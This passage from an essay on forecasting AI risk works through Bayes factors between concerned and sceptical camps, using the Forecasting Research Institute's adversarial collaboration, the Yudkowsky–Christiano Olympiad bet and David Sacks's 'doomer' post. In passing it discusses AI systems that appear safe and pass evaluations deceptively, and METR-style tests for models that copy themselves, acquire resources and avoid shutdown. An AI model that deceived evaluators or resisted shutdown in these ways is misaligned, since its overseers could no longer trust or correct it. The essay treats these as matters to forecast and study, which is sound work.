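Short-term accuracy also hasn't shown whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a near-zero correlation between forecasters' accuracy on 38 resolved questions from a 2022 tournament and their beliefs about long-term risks.

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, generalizes this. Astronomers can settle how likely an asteroid is to hit the Earth without waiting for a collision, because they agree on how orbits work and every routine observation refines the estimate. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism. If one model of the world predicts doom and another predicts safety, and both fit the history of AI so far equally well, the Bayes factor is about 1, and more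 data of the same kind won't help decide between them. The essay adds that people with different frameworks may move in opposite directions on the same news, such as a new AI model that finds many unknown software flaws.

A commenter objected that the world is full of strong evidence. People who argue about doom, the commenter said, rely on beliefs about algorithms, economics and politics that we can check against what we see every day. The essay's author replied that even a lot of data doesn't help unless it discriminates between the hypotheses.

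The essay's conclusion follows if both models fit the record equally well, but the essay is too quick to assume that they do. It treats the rival views as if they predicted the record perfectly, and real camps don't. They gave different probabilities to many things that have since happened, and even a slight difference provides some evidence for one camp over the other. A Bayes factor near 1 so far also doesn't limit what the next one could be. The author seems to accept this in practice, since the proposed remedy is for both sides to agree on precursors, meaning earlier events that they would interpret in the same way.

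Good behaviour by today's AI systems is weak evidence too, as Anthropic's warning about the most pessimistic scenarios implied. The participants in Asterisk's exchange, including the sceptics, all expected AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations don't detect. If a safe system passes a test 95% of the time and one that only appears safe passes 90% of the time, a pass favours safety by a factor of 1.06 and a failure counts against it by a factor of 2. Failures are rare either way, so the test provides only about 0.007 bits of information on average. A test that deceptive systems passed much less often would provide far more.

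### Moving the boundary

The laboratory observation provides a total of 0.136 bits of information about the six sub-scenarios, however anyone groups them. The grouping only determines how much of that information counts as between camps rather than within them.

Some people would group the scenarios differently. Kapoor and colleagues drew a chart with one corner for people who expect superintelligence to overcome every bottleneck, whether they welcome the prospect or fear it. A rough version of that boundary puts runaway takeoff and easy alignment on one side, and gradual loss of control, misuse, stall and slow absorption on the other. Regrouping the scenarios this way doesn't change their probabilities or likelihoods.

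| Where the line runs | Laboratories: share between groups | Blackout: share between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Is a catastrophe a serious prospect? | 4% | 98% |
| Will superintelligence sweep aside every bottleneck? | 76% | 5% |

The closeness of the laboratories used to be a point of dispute among concerned people, but it is now strong evidence between the groups (0.104 of the 0.136 bits). The blackout used to separate the camps almost perfectly. It now provides very little evidence about which group is right, because each group contains sub-scenarios that made it likely and others that made it unlikely.

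Real evidence can have this effect too. Kapoor and colleagues plan regular tests of whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, where nobody can simply check an answer. In the first round, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. This counts against the idea that AI is about to take over AI research by itself, and so against the forecasts of both an executive who expects a century of progress in a few years and a critic who expects the same speed to end in disaster. The result helps show how sudden the change will be, but on the question of catastrophe it mostly shifts weight from fast accounts to slow ones within each camp.

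The claim that most evidence stays inside the camps is therefore always about a particular pair of camps. The choice of boundary isn't arbitrary, because it depends on the decision being made. A government deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe needs the first line in the table, while one deciding whether it has two years or twenty to retrain its civil servants is better served by the second. Nobody should choose the line after seeing the evidence, since almost any result can look decisive or irrelevant depending on where the line is.

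### What happens when evidence accumulates

One observation may barely change the odds between camps. As observations accumulate, though, a camp's odds depend more and more on how well its best sub-scenario predicts them, even if that sub-scenario started with little weight.

The cleanest way to show this is with log loss, a standard penalty for probability forecasts. A forecaster who gave 50% to what happened loses one bit, one who gave 25% loses two, and one who gave 100% loses nothing. The losses add up from one observation to the next. As *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) proves in a short appendix, a mixture can never fall far behind its best member:

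mixture's total loss ≤ best sub-scenario's total loss + log₂(1 ÷ that sub-scenario's starting weight)

The mixture's probability for the whole record is the sum of each sub-scenario's weight times the probability it gave to the record. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the best sub-scenario's term. Taking logarithms gives the formula.

If a sub-scenario starts with 10% of a camp's weight, the camp therefore loses at most 3.3 bits, or a factor of ten in the odds, compared with having believed it all along, since log₂(10) is about 3.3. The limit is about 6.6 bits for a weight of 1% and about 20 bits for one in a million. It doesn't grow with the number of observations.

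The bound doesn't require any sub-scenario to be true. Computer scientists study it as a game called prediction with expert advice. In the version described by *Generalised Mixability, Constant Regret, and Bayesian Updating* (2014), a player hears several experts' forecasts in each round, makes a forecast, and tries to finish with a total loss close to that of the best expert. *Competing with Gaussian linear experts* (2009) points out that the usual method for log loss is practically the same as Bayes' rule, except that the experts don't have to follow any strategy and can be inconsistent or change their minds. The player averages all the experts' forecasts, with weights that depend on how well each expert has done, rather than trying to pick out the best one.

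For example, suppose the concerned camp puts 10% of its weight on an unfashionable sub-scenario in which each of a series of observations has an 80% probability. Each observation has a 40% probability under the rest of the camp's view and 60% under the sceptical camp's. All of the observations come true and, for simplicity, they are independent once the sub-scenario is known.

| Observations so far | Weight of the unfashionable sub-scenario | Bayes factor between the camps |
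|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1 |
| 1 | 18% | 1.4 for the sceptics |
| 4 | 64% | 2.0 for the sceptics |
| 8 | 97% | 1.03 for the concerned camp |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 32 for the concerned camp |

The sceptics rightly gain from the first few observations, because the concerned camp had put most of its belief in the wrong sub-scenarios. Then the camp's weight moves to the sub-scenario that keeps predicting correctly, and the trend reverses. After 20 observations, that unfashionable sub-scenario on its own would have beaten the sceptics by 315 to 1. The whole camp beats them by 32 to 1, which is lower by almost exactly the factor of ten that the bound allows.

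However, the long run can be very long. If observations of this quality came once a year, the concerned camp would spend seven years behind a rival that predicted worse than the camp's own best sub-scenario. Real observations are often weaker, and they come in clusters. Ten news stories about the same model release provide far less evidence than ten independent observations.

The best-member rule got the direction wrong for the laboratories, but it looks more reasonable over a long record. Comparing the camps by their best sub-scenarios then gives nearly the right answer, provided each sub-scenario's score is lowered to account for its small starting weight. The bound doesn't cover a sub-scenario that nobody had thought of at the start, because it has no weight of its own, although a camp with a catch-all has reserved some weight for it.

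If the best sub-scenarios in the two camps make the same predictions, even a very long record won't show which camp is right. Suppose gradual loss of control and slow absorption give identical probabilities to everything that happens over the next twenty years, while every other sub-scenario in the example predicts badly. Gradual loss of control started with 40% of its camp's probability, and slow absorption with 30% of its own camp's. The Bayes factor between the camps will settle at 40 to 30, or 1.33, and a person who began with even odds will end at 57% for the concerned camp. They will have nearly ruled out the other sub-scenarios but still won't know whether people are in control. New evidence will change that figure only if the two remaining sub-scenarios give it different probabilities.

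## What happened when both sides wrote down their forecasts in advance?

The examples so far have mostly used invented likelihoods, but real ones exist because people on both sides have stated probabilities for specific events in advance. In the most thorough exercise of this kind, committed sceptics and committed worriers spent two months together working out what would change their minds.

### Eight weeks of argument

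In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk. In this kind of study, people who disagree work together under neutral moderators and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change each of their views. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a journal version appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

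The sceptical group had eleven members, nine of them "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. All eleven had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in a tournament the year before. The concerned group consisted of eleven AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists, and the organizers expected each of them to put the risk above 10%. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups argued on an online forum and in moderated video calls, where participants had to summarize the opposing view. By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did.

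The two sides moved only slightly closer together. Both forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the study defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. In odds, the concerned median was 333 times the sceptical median at the start and 208 times at the end, so the gap shrank by about 0.7 bits from 8.4. Even this narrowing depends on using medians, because the sceptics' mean forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

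Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but mostly not because a sceptic had persuaded them. GPT-4 had just come out, and three of the six said that governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously than they had expected. One of them went from 60% to 30%. Another participant went from 65% to 55% after deciding that an AI takeover that leaves people alive was more likely than they had thought. This counted as a fall in risk in the study, but under the broader definition used for the camps, which includes the permanent loss of human control, the participant had only moved probability from one scenario within the concerned view to another.

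One sceptic with an extremely low forecast applied the rule that people shouldn't be able to predict which way their own estimate will move. The sceptic saw a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change the forecast, almost certainly upwards, and concluded that it must already be too low. The sceptic raised it tenfold, to 0.00001%, and after more revisions ended at 0.0001%, a figure chosen "with frankly very little in the way of logic".

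Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, saw no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement where 50 to 100 had not, though two months may have been too short (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). Academics in other fields who have tried adversarial collaboration also rarely give up their theories. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated. One of the last group wrote that "each theory has evolved a bit", which fairly describes updating within camps.

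A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study drew a harsher conclusion. If a long argument about the future fails to move smart people with good predictive records, the commenter wrote, that is an extremely strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. This would be more convincing if people with good short-term records were also more reliable about 2100, but the tournament that the sceptics came from has since produced little evidence that they are.

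### Two ways to measure a question

The participants and organizers proposed about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all to be settled by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and the risk of catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The researchers then calculated the risk implied by a "no".

Two measures rank the questions. Both start from a standard way of comparing two probabilities, p and q, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

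D(p, q) = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

It is the extra log loss that someone should expect from believing q when the right probability is p. Now let U be the ultimate question, whether AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and C a candidate crux. The value of information is how far one person expects the answer to C to move their belief about U:

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

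This is the expected information of the previous section, except that it concerns catastrophe rather than camps, and Rosenberg and colleagues use logarithms to base 10, so their values have to be multiplied by 3.3 to give bits. In one of their examples, a person puts the risk at 20% and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show a certain dangerous behaviour by 2030. The person would put the risk at 28% if it did and 15.7% if it didn't. The value of information is 0.0045, or 0.015 bits. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would provide 0.72 bits, so the question provides about 2% of the maximum. Only a few of the study's questions reached that level for the median concerned participant.

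The value of discrimination applies to two people. Their disagreement is the divergence counted in both directions:

gap = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

This simplifies to the difference between their probabilities, a and b, multiplied by the difference between the logarithms of their odds. The value of discrimination is how much they can expect the gap to shrink once they know the answer to C:

value of discrimination = gap now − [P(C) × gap if C + P(not C) × gap if not C]

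The researchers calculated P(C) by taking the geometric mean of the odds from the two people's forecasts. A negative value means the answer is likely to move the two people further apart.

### The best question they found

The strongest question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the wild. Counting two slightly different wordings, this was the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

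The report works through the example of Blake, a sceptic who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant at 22.9%. (Both names are aliases.)

| | Blake | Yael | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that METR finds the capabilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
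| Risk if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Their combined probability for a "yes" is 22%, so the expected difference afterwards is about 21.7 points, about 1 point less than now. On the logarithmic measure, the gap shrinks by 5.35%. A "yes" would push them further apart. The expected narrowing comes from the more likely "no", after which Yael would worry less and Blake would hardly move.

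The narrowing comes entirely from their different forecasts of whether METR would find the capabilities. With Yael's probability of 31.5%, the expected difference between their estimates afterwards is still 22.7 points, because a coherent person's expected future estimate equals the present one. With Blake's 15%, it is 20.9. If they had agreed on the probability, neither could have expected METR's finding to bring them closer.

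For someone undecided between the groups, the METR question is more informative than a 5% narrowing suggests. The median concerned participant put the probability of a "yes" at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 1%. If we treat these as the two camps' overall probabilities, a "yes" would favour the concerned camp by 25 to 1 and a "no" would favour the sceptics by 1.3 to 1. The expected information about which camp is right is 0.11 bits, compared with 0.006 for the clustered laboratories. A result that should change an undecided person's view substantially can therefore leave a committed person's risk estimate almost unchanged.

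The median sceptic would still go from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the capabilities. That is roughly what we'd expect from someone who already gave the concerned view a small weight. A person who gives that view a 0.4% chance of being right, puts the risk at 25% if it is, and otherwise sees almost no danger starts at 0.1%. Evidence that is 25 times as likely if the concerned view is right than if it is wrong would take them to a little over 2%. But they couldn't have thought a rise this large was likely beforehand, because someone at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%.

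The Forecasting Research Institute offered a general reason for the modest results. If people disagree a lot, it is likely that no single question would greatly reduce their disagreement, because "if such a question existed, they would already disagree less". This is only partly right, because a single question can still resolve a large disagreement if the two sides expect different answers to it. In another of the report's examples, one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree now because one gives the growth a 1% chance and the other 44%, and learning the answer would close more than 99% of the gap. In the real study, when the groups expected different answers to a question, they seldom agreed on what the answers would mean.

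### What each group wanted to know

Each figure in the table is a question's value to the group's median member, as a percentage of the value the oracle would provide.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2.04% | under 0.01% |
| Experts accept a solution in principle to the alignment problem | 1.51% | 0.01% |
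| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous capabilities | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters become over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0% | 0.45% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 0% | 0% |

Apart from the METR question, the lists have little in common. The concerned group mostly wanted to know about alignment, and the sceptics about lethal technology and AI systems that seek power. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, Karger explained the war question by saying that a war could set off a race to build more powerful AI. Each group had eleven people, so the exact order of the questions is uncertain. When the researchers resampled the participants to see how much was due to chance, the top few questions kept their ranks, but most of the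 sceptics' ranking was noise.

For both groups, the most informative question to be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If the five alignment researchers became less worried, the median concerned participant's forecast would drop from 25% to 6%, and the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants were simply deferring to people they trust. They think participants more likely reasoned that something important must have happened if those people had changed their minds by 2030. If so, the question partly stands in for evidence that nobody can describe yet, much as a catch-all does for undescribed scenarios.

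News about capabilities, which makes up most of the public argument, would do little to change the sceptics' forecasts. They already expected AI to become good at programming, and gave a 70% chance that it would reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code before 2030, slightly above the concerned group's 65%. The median sceptic put the risk at 0.12% whether or not this happened.

In a longer survey of outcomes, the median sceptic gave only a 10% chance that nobody would develop "powerful AI" by 2100, meaning AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. The median in the concerned group was 12%. A permanent stall was therefore a minor part of these sceptics' views. They gave about 20% to powerful AI being developed but not widely deployed, and about 39% to it being widely used without a disaster, which is the sum of the medians for moderate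 and high human well-being. Medians from different questions don't add up properly, so these are not exact weights, but they are among the few numbers available on views within the sceptical camp.

Much of the disagreement was about timing. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a broad set of bad outcomes within a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The sceptics gave 30%. For the period before 2100, however, the concerned group gave 35% and the sceptics only 7.6%. The concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Many of these people would be in the same camp if camps were defined by the risk they see at any time, rather than the risk they see this century, which divides them sharply.

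### The disagreements inside each group

The Institute remarks that neither group is a monolith, because members of each disagree about what the dangers are as well as how likely they are. In the forecasts, people on the same side also drew opposite conclusions from the same event.

If METR found the dangerous capabilities, one concerned participant would add ten points to their risk estimate because powerful AI must be closer. Another would worry slightly less, since evaluators good enough to catch the behaviour by 2030 might also help to prevent a disaster. A third saw both arguments and didn't know how to weigh them. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, six of the eleven concerned participants would lower their risk estimates and five would raise them. Some took such growth as a sign that people can control very capable AI, and others as a sign that dangerous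 AI was coming. Among the sceptics, five would raise their estimates, two would lower them and four would leave them unchanged.

The growth question would be very informative to individual concerned participants, with a median of 8.9% of the maximum, higher than for any question due by 2030. But the answer would move their forecasts in different directions, so the group's average could stay nearly the same even if most members changed their forecasts a lot.

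People's conditional forecasts can also be unstable. One question asked about two AI-caused disasters before 2030, the second larger than the first. After thinking for about ten minutes, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk of existential catastrophe to 37%. With an hour to consider a more detailed version, the median was 17%, below where the group started. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also tended to say that new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates, but several later lowered them because of the political response to GPT-4. People's forecasts of their own future opinions are useful for comparing questions, but they are weak evidence of what people will do when the event happens.

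### The tournament's first results

The sceptics came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and experts between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, including four about AI performance. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). The fourth was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The Forecasting Research Institute reports how probable each group had thought the results that occurred:

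| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, or six bits of evidence. Someone who began with equal trust in the two groups would then be 98% sure that the experts had the more accurate view.

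Multiplying is correct only if, once we know which group is right, learning one result wouldn't change our forecast for the next. But these results largely reflect a single fact, that language models improved quickly after 2022. A forecaster who had learned about the MATH score in advance would have raised their forecasts for the other three.

A simple model shows how much difference this makes. In it, AI progress is either fast or slow, and each of the four results has an 80% probability if progress is fast and 5% if it is slow. Experts give fast progress a 26% chance, and superforecasters give it 6%. The experts' probability for each result is then 24.5% and the superforecasters' is 9.5%, close to the real averages of 24.6% and 9.7%. Multiplying these probabilities as if the results were independent would make the experts' probability of all four occurring 44 times the superforecasters'.

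The correct calculation updates both groups' probabilities of fast progress after every result. The first result favours the experts by 2.6 to 1. It also leaves the superforecasters about 50% sure of fast progress, so the second result surprises them much less and favours the experts by only 1.6 to 1. The third adds a factor of 1.05 and the fourth almost nothing. Together the four results favour the experts by 4.3 to 1, or about two bits instead of five and a half. A hundred more results of the same kind wouldn't raise this ratio, because 4.3 is 26% divided by 6%, the probabilities that the two groups initially gave to fast progress. The numbers for fast and slow progress are invented, and the real results surely had some independent causes, so the right figure lies somewhere between 4 and 65, probably closer to 4.

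Whichever odds are used, they compare experts with superforecasters, and these groups are not the same as the camps. The median AI expert in the tournament put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Many people in the concerned camp would find both numbers low. Someone who trusted the two medians equally would start with an estimate of 1.7%. If they took the results as evidence about whose risk estimate to believe, their estimate would rise to 2.5% at odds of 4.3 to 1 in the experts' favor, and to 3.0% at 65 to 1.

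The experts forecast AI test scores more accurately, but that may not mean they are right about extinction. They were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, and there their forecasts were less accurate. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Both groups greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and again the experts were further off. Perhaps the experts expected technology in general to move faster, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for hydrogen.

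Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change. Accuracy also had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. Many of the questions were about climate, energy or weapons, so this is a limited test of judgement about AI, but the results don't suggest that the better forecasters had already worked out who is right about it.

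Finding out whether such results change minds requires asking the same people again. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the median date for human-level AI in surveys of AI researchers has moved from 2061 to 2047, but this could be real updating or the old habit of placing it 15 to 25 years ahead. The Institute's newer expert panel, LEAP, is meant to do better by returning to the same members, which can show who moved as well as how the median changed. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) included 277 experts and 58 superforecasters. The panel sometimes asks about a single sub-scenario, such as AI speeding up its own development, the subject of the wave behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In June 2026 the Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*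 (2026) presented the first repeat of a question from the panel's opening round a year earlier.

### The Olympiad bet

Two members of the concerned camp had also bet on one of the four AI results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI will probably kill everyone, expects AI to become overwhelmingly powerful quite suddenly. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who also takes catastrophe seriously, thought progress would more likely be gradual and visible in the economy first. In late 2021 they looked for a near-term question they disagreed on and settled on whether an AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%.

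Christiano set out the stakes in early 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. Yudkowsky's forecast made an AI gold medal twice as likely as Christiano's did, so Yudkowsky would gain one bit of evidence in his favor if an AI won. Christiano would gain an eighth of a bit if no AI won, because he gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%. An onlooker who trusted the two men equally could expect to gain 0.011 bits from the bet, since the more likely outcome would reveal little about whose view was right.

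He also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", an abrupt jump to very powerful AI, from 30% to 50%. To be consistent, he then had to lower it to about 28% if no medal came. If a hard takeoff carries a 60% risk of catastrophe and a gradual one 20%, as in the earlier invented example, that move from 30% to 50% would raise the total risk from 32% to 40%. None of that increase would come from becoming more confident that the concerned camp is right.

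Christiano at first suggested that if Yudkowsky won, an observer should give him twice as much weight. A commenter thought 1.05 times would be more reasonable, because neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed, replying that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people really want to know whose model of AI is right. He had already warned that the result would be weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in busy fields, because few people had been investing in theorem proving. In the same discussion, he remarked that worldviews usually get "modestly undermined" rather than falsified.

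In July 2025, experimental systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal. A prediction market on the bet resolved to "yes", and Christiano confirmed the outcome. By then, one commenter admitted losing track of which models of the world had led to the disagreement.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (August 2025) argues that the medal showed little about new abilities. On a difficulty scale used by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, the five solved problems were rated 25 or below and the sixth 50. AI had already solved a problem rated 30 that spring and one rated 40 the year before, but none rated close to 50. The contest therefore had almost no problems in the range that would have shown how far AI had advanced. Epoch AI did see a gain in reliability, since the systems had one attempt at each problem and made no logical errors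 in the five they solved.

That doesn't cancel Yudkowsky's bit of evidence. Epoch AI asked what the medal added to what people knew by the summer of 2025, while the bet was about forecasts made more than three years earlier. Most of the news came in between, as AI systems progressed through easier problems. But using a medal as the test did add luck. Christiano had pointed out that with four contests to try, one might well be unusually easy for a machine. He was more confident about the hardest problem, which he gave AI a 4% chance of solving, though he thought that test was noisy too. In 2025 both systems failed to solve the hardest problem.

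The bet was between two members of one camp, but the medal can also be used to score forecasters outside it. The tournament's superforecasters, most of whom thought extinction from AI very unlikely, had given gold a 2.3% chance. Christiano's 8% was 3.5 times as high, so he outscored them by 1.8 bits, though the comparison is rough because the terms were not identical. He lost one bit to Yudkowsky on the same result.

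## Did the lack of a runaway takeoff refute the people who fear AI catastrophe?

On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, an investor and then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, posted on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said doomers had predicted that the leading AI model would improve itself, leave the others "in the dust" and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He argued that instead the leading models had similar benchmark scores, companies kept leapfrogging each other with new releases, and models were specialising in coding, mathematics or personality, whereas a runaway system should have become best at everything.

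According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, Sacks' main point was that fear of one model dominating all the others now looked far-fetched. He acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic" and could change. He also worried that corporations and the state would combine their power and use AI for censorship, though he thought competition made this less likely. So he rejected one account of how AI could go wrong but kept some belief in another.

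The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted the post on his blog under the title *David Sacks is correct* and called the replies he linked to "rather unconvincing". His own claim was narrower. He was pleased with GPT-5, which OpenAI had just released, but thought it counted against the more extreme scenarios, "whether destructive or utopian". Cowen separated these scenarios from the rest roughly where Kapoor and colleagues did. In the invented example, a close race was much stronger evidence for choosing between the two sides of that division than for judging whether a catastrophe is a serious prospect, so Cowen's claim is easier to defend than Sacks's headline.

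Still, Sacks has a point about history. Runaway takeoff is the concerned camp's oldest well-known scenario, and the 2020 survey of AI safety and governance researchers suggested that the camp's argument once depended on it more than it does now. A camp that gave such prominence to one system leaving everyone behind should lose some credibility when several companies stay level for years, because a scenario its members can drop without losing any was never really a prediction.

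### What the replies said

Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* replied that progress remained rapid. METR tracks the length of the software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, and GPT-5 was right on the exponential trend. Transformer blamed the disappointment on the name, since GPT-5 was not a much bigger model than its predecessors and a big leap was never likely. The same issue reported a METR finding that automatically scored benchmarks may overstate how useful AI's code is in practice.

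This is a good answer to someone who thinks AI has stalled, but Sacks had praised the "strong improvement" across the top companies. Transformer did not address his argument, which was about one system pulling away from the rest.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, gave a better answer: almost nobody's median forecast had put AGI in 2025 or earlier. He compared the triumphant reactions that summer to dismissing someone who had warned in 1906 that the risk of war between the great powers was growing, and telling them in 1911 that the fever dream was over because there had been no war. He granted that the race was closer than one would have expected.

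Sacks's wording supports Mowshowitz. Sacks wrote that leapfrogging "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". That is true, so the leapfrogging shows that nobody had achieved rapid take-off by August 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about 2027 or 2035. Many forecasts of AI catastrophe, including most of the scenarios in the 2020 survey, also don't depend on a single dominant system emerging at any date.

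### How much should the close race have cost?

To estimate the Bayes factor, we need to know how much probability the concerned camp gave to runaway takeoff, and how unlikely a close race in August 2025 would have been under that scenario. Sacks named no forecaster and gave no numbers, so we have to get both estimates from elsewhere.

The survey provides a low and a high weight for the single-superintelligence scenario. The average respondent gave it about 16% of the probability of catastrophe, and at least one gave it 70% or more. Suppose the close race had a probability of 0.8 under every other sub-scenario, concerned or sceptical. Under the single-superintelligence scenario, someone who thought a runaway leader should already be visible by 2025 might have put that probability at 0.2. Someone who expected the takeoff later would have put it nearly as high as under the others, say 0.75,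 because the years before a takeoff can look like any other race.

With a weight of 70% and a likelihood of 0.2, the camp's overall probability is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, and the Bayes factor is 0.8 ÷ 0.38, or 2.1 in favour of the sceptics. The other combinations give much less:

| Bayes factor in favour of the sceptics | Runaway takeoff had 16% of the weight | Runaway takeoff had 70% of the weight |
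|---|---|---|
| A leader should have been visible by 2025 | 1.14 | 2.1 |
| The takeoff was due later | 1.01 | 1.05 |

In the top right-hand corner, a person who started with even odds between the camps ends at 68% for the sceptics, compared with 50% to 53% everywhere else. If everyone in the worried camp had been certain of a runaway leader by 2025, the factor would have been 4, which is real evidence against that camp but doesn't refute it.

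The size of the update depends heavily on the weight given to runaway takeoff, but only if the takeoff was already due. The bottom row looks closer to what people in the camp believed. Even *AI 2027*, the fast scenario published four months before Sacks's post, put its takeoff in 2027. Sacks would have had a stronger case if he had said that one version of the worry had become less likely. In the top right-hand case, runaway takeoff falls from 70% of the camp's weight to 37%, which is a big change for anyone planning how to prevent a disaster.

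His second and third observations mostly follow from the first. If the leading models are close in ability, almost any new release will overtake the last one, and small differences in emphasis will decide which model is best at what. Multiplying three factors of 2.1, one for each observation, would give more than 9 and overstate the evidence.

The LessWrong essay *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* warns against counting the same evidence repeatedly. Suppose someone's theory of AI made GPT-4 improbable. They should lower their confidence in it once for that, and not again for every later paper that presents another way to steer such models. Someone who lets each paper shift their gut feeling slightly in the same direction can end up with what feels like a giant update from a single observation.

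### What had the older arguments predicted?

The essay responded to a view that had become common on LessWrong itself. People who held this view argued that Yudkowsky had built detailed models of how AI would develop, and that these implied less smooth progress than actually occurred and failed to predict how language models would behave. They concluded that any honest reasoner should move away from his position, though how far was debatable.

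The essay takes no side on whether that is correct, but objects that few of the people demanding the update could say what Yudkowsky's models made probable. To estimate a likelihood, you have to reason as if the hypothesis were true, even if you think it is wrong. This is easy with a bent coin, because a world containing a bent coin looks like ours, but hard with somebody else's theory of superhuman AI. The essay suggests that people should at least be able to pass an "Ideological Turing Test" by describing a position so well that its holders would take them for one of their own.

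In 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had treated it as a hard problem to specify what people value in a form that could tell good outcomes from bad ones. He said GPT-4 could already do this about as well as an ordinary person when asked, so part of the problem had turned out easier than they had implied, and they should be less pessimistic. Yudkowsky and others replied that he had misread them. They said they had always expected a sufficiently capable AI to understand what people want, and that the hard part was making it care. Yudkowsky usually compares this to evolution. People know that natural selection shaped them to have as many surviving children as possible, but most of them want other things.

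Barnett's point was about having a usable standard that people could inspect and train towards, and a model can supply one whether or not it cares about human values. He had not accused his opponents of predicting that AI would fail to understand those values. A defender of the older argument can reply that the standard has to hold up when a much smarter system searches for outcomes that score well but are terrible, and that nobody had shown GPT-4's judgement could do this.

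Everyone in this argument accepts that GPT-4 has decent judgement about human values, but they disagree about how probable the older view made that outcome. Suppose the sceptics' "easy alignment" scenario gave a 95% probability to a pre-superhuman AI with such judgement. GPT-4 then favours easy alignment by 3.2 to 1 if the older view gave it 30%, but by only 1.06 to 1 if the older view gave it 90%. The original texts give no probabilities and were written long before anyone had a language model to test, and careful readers still infer different numbers from them.

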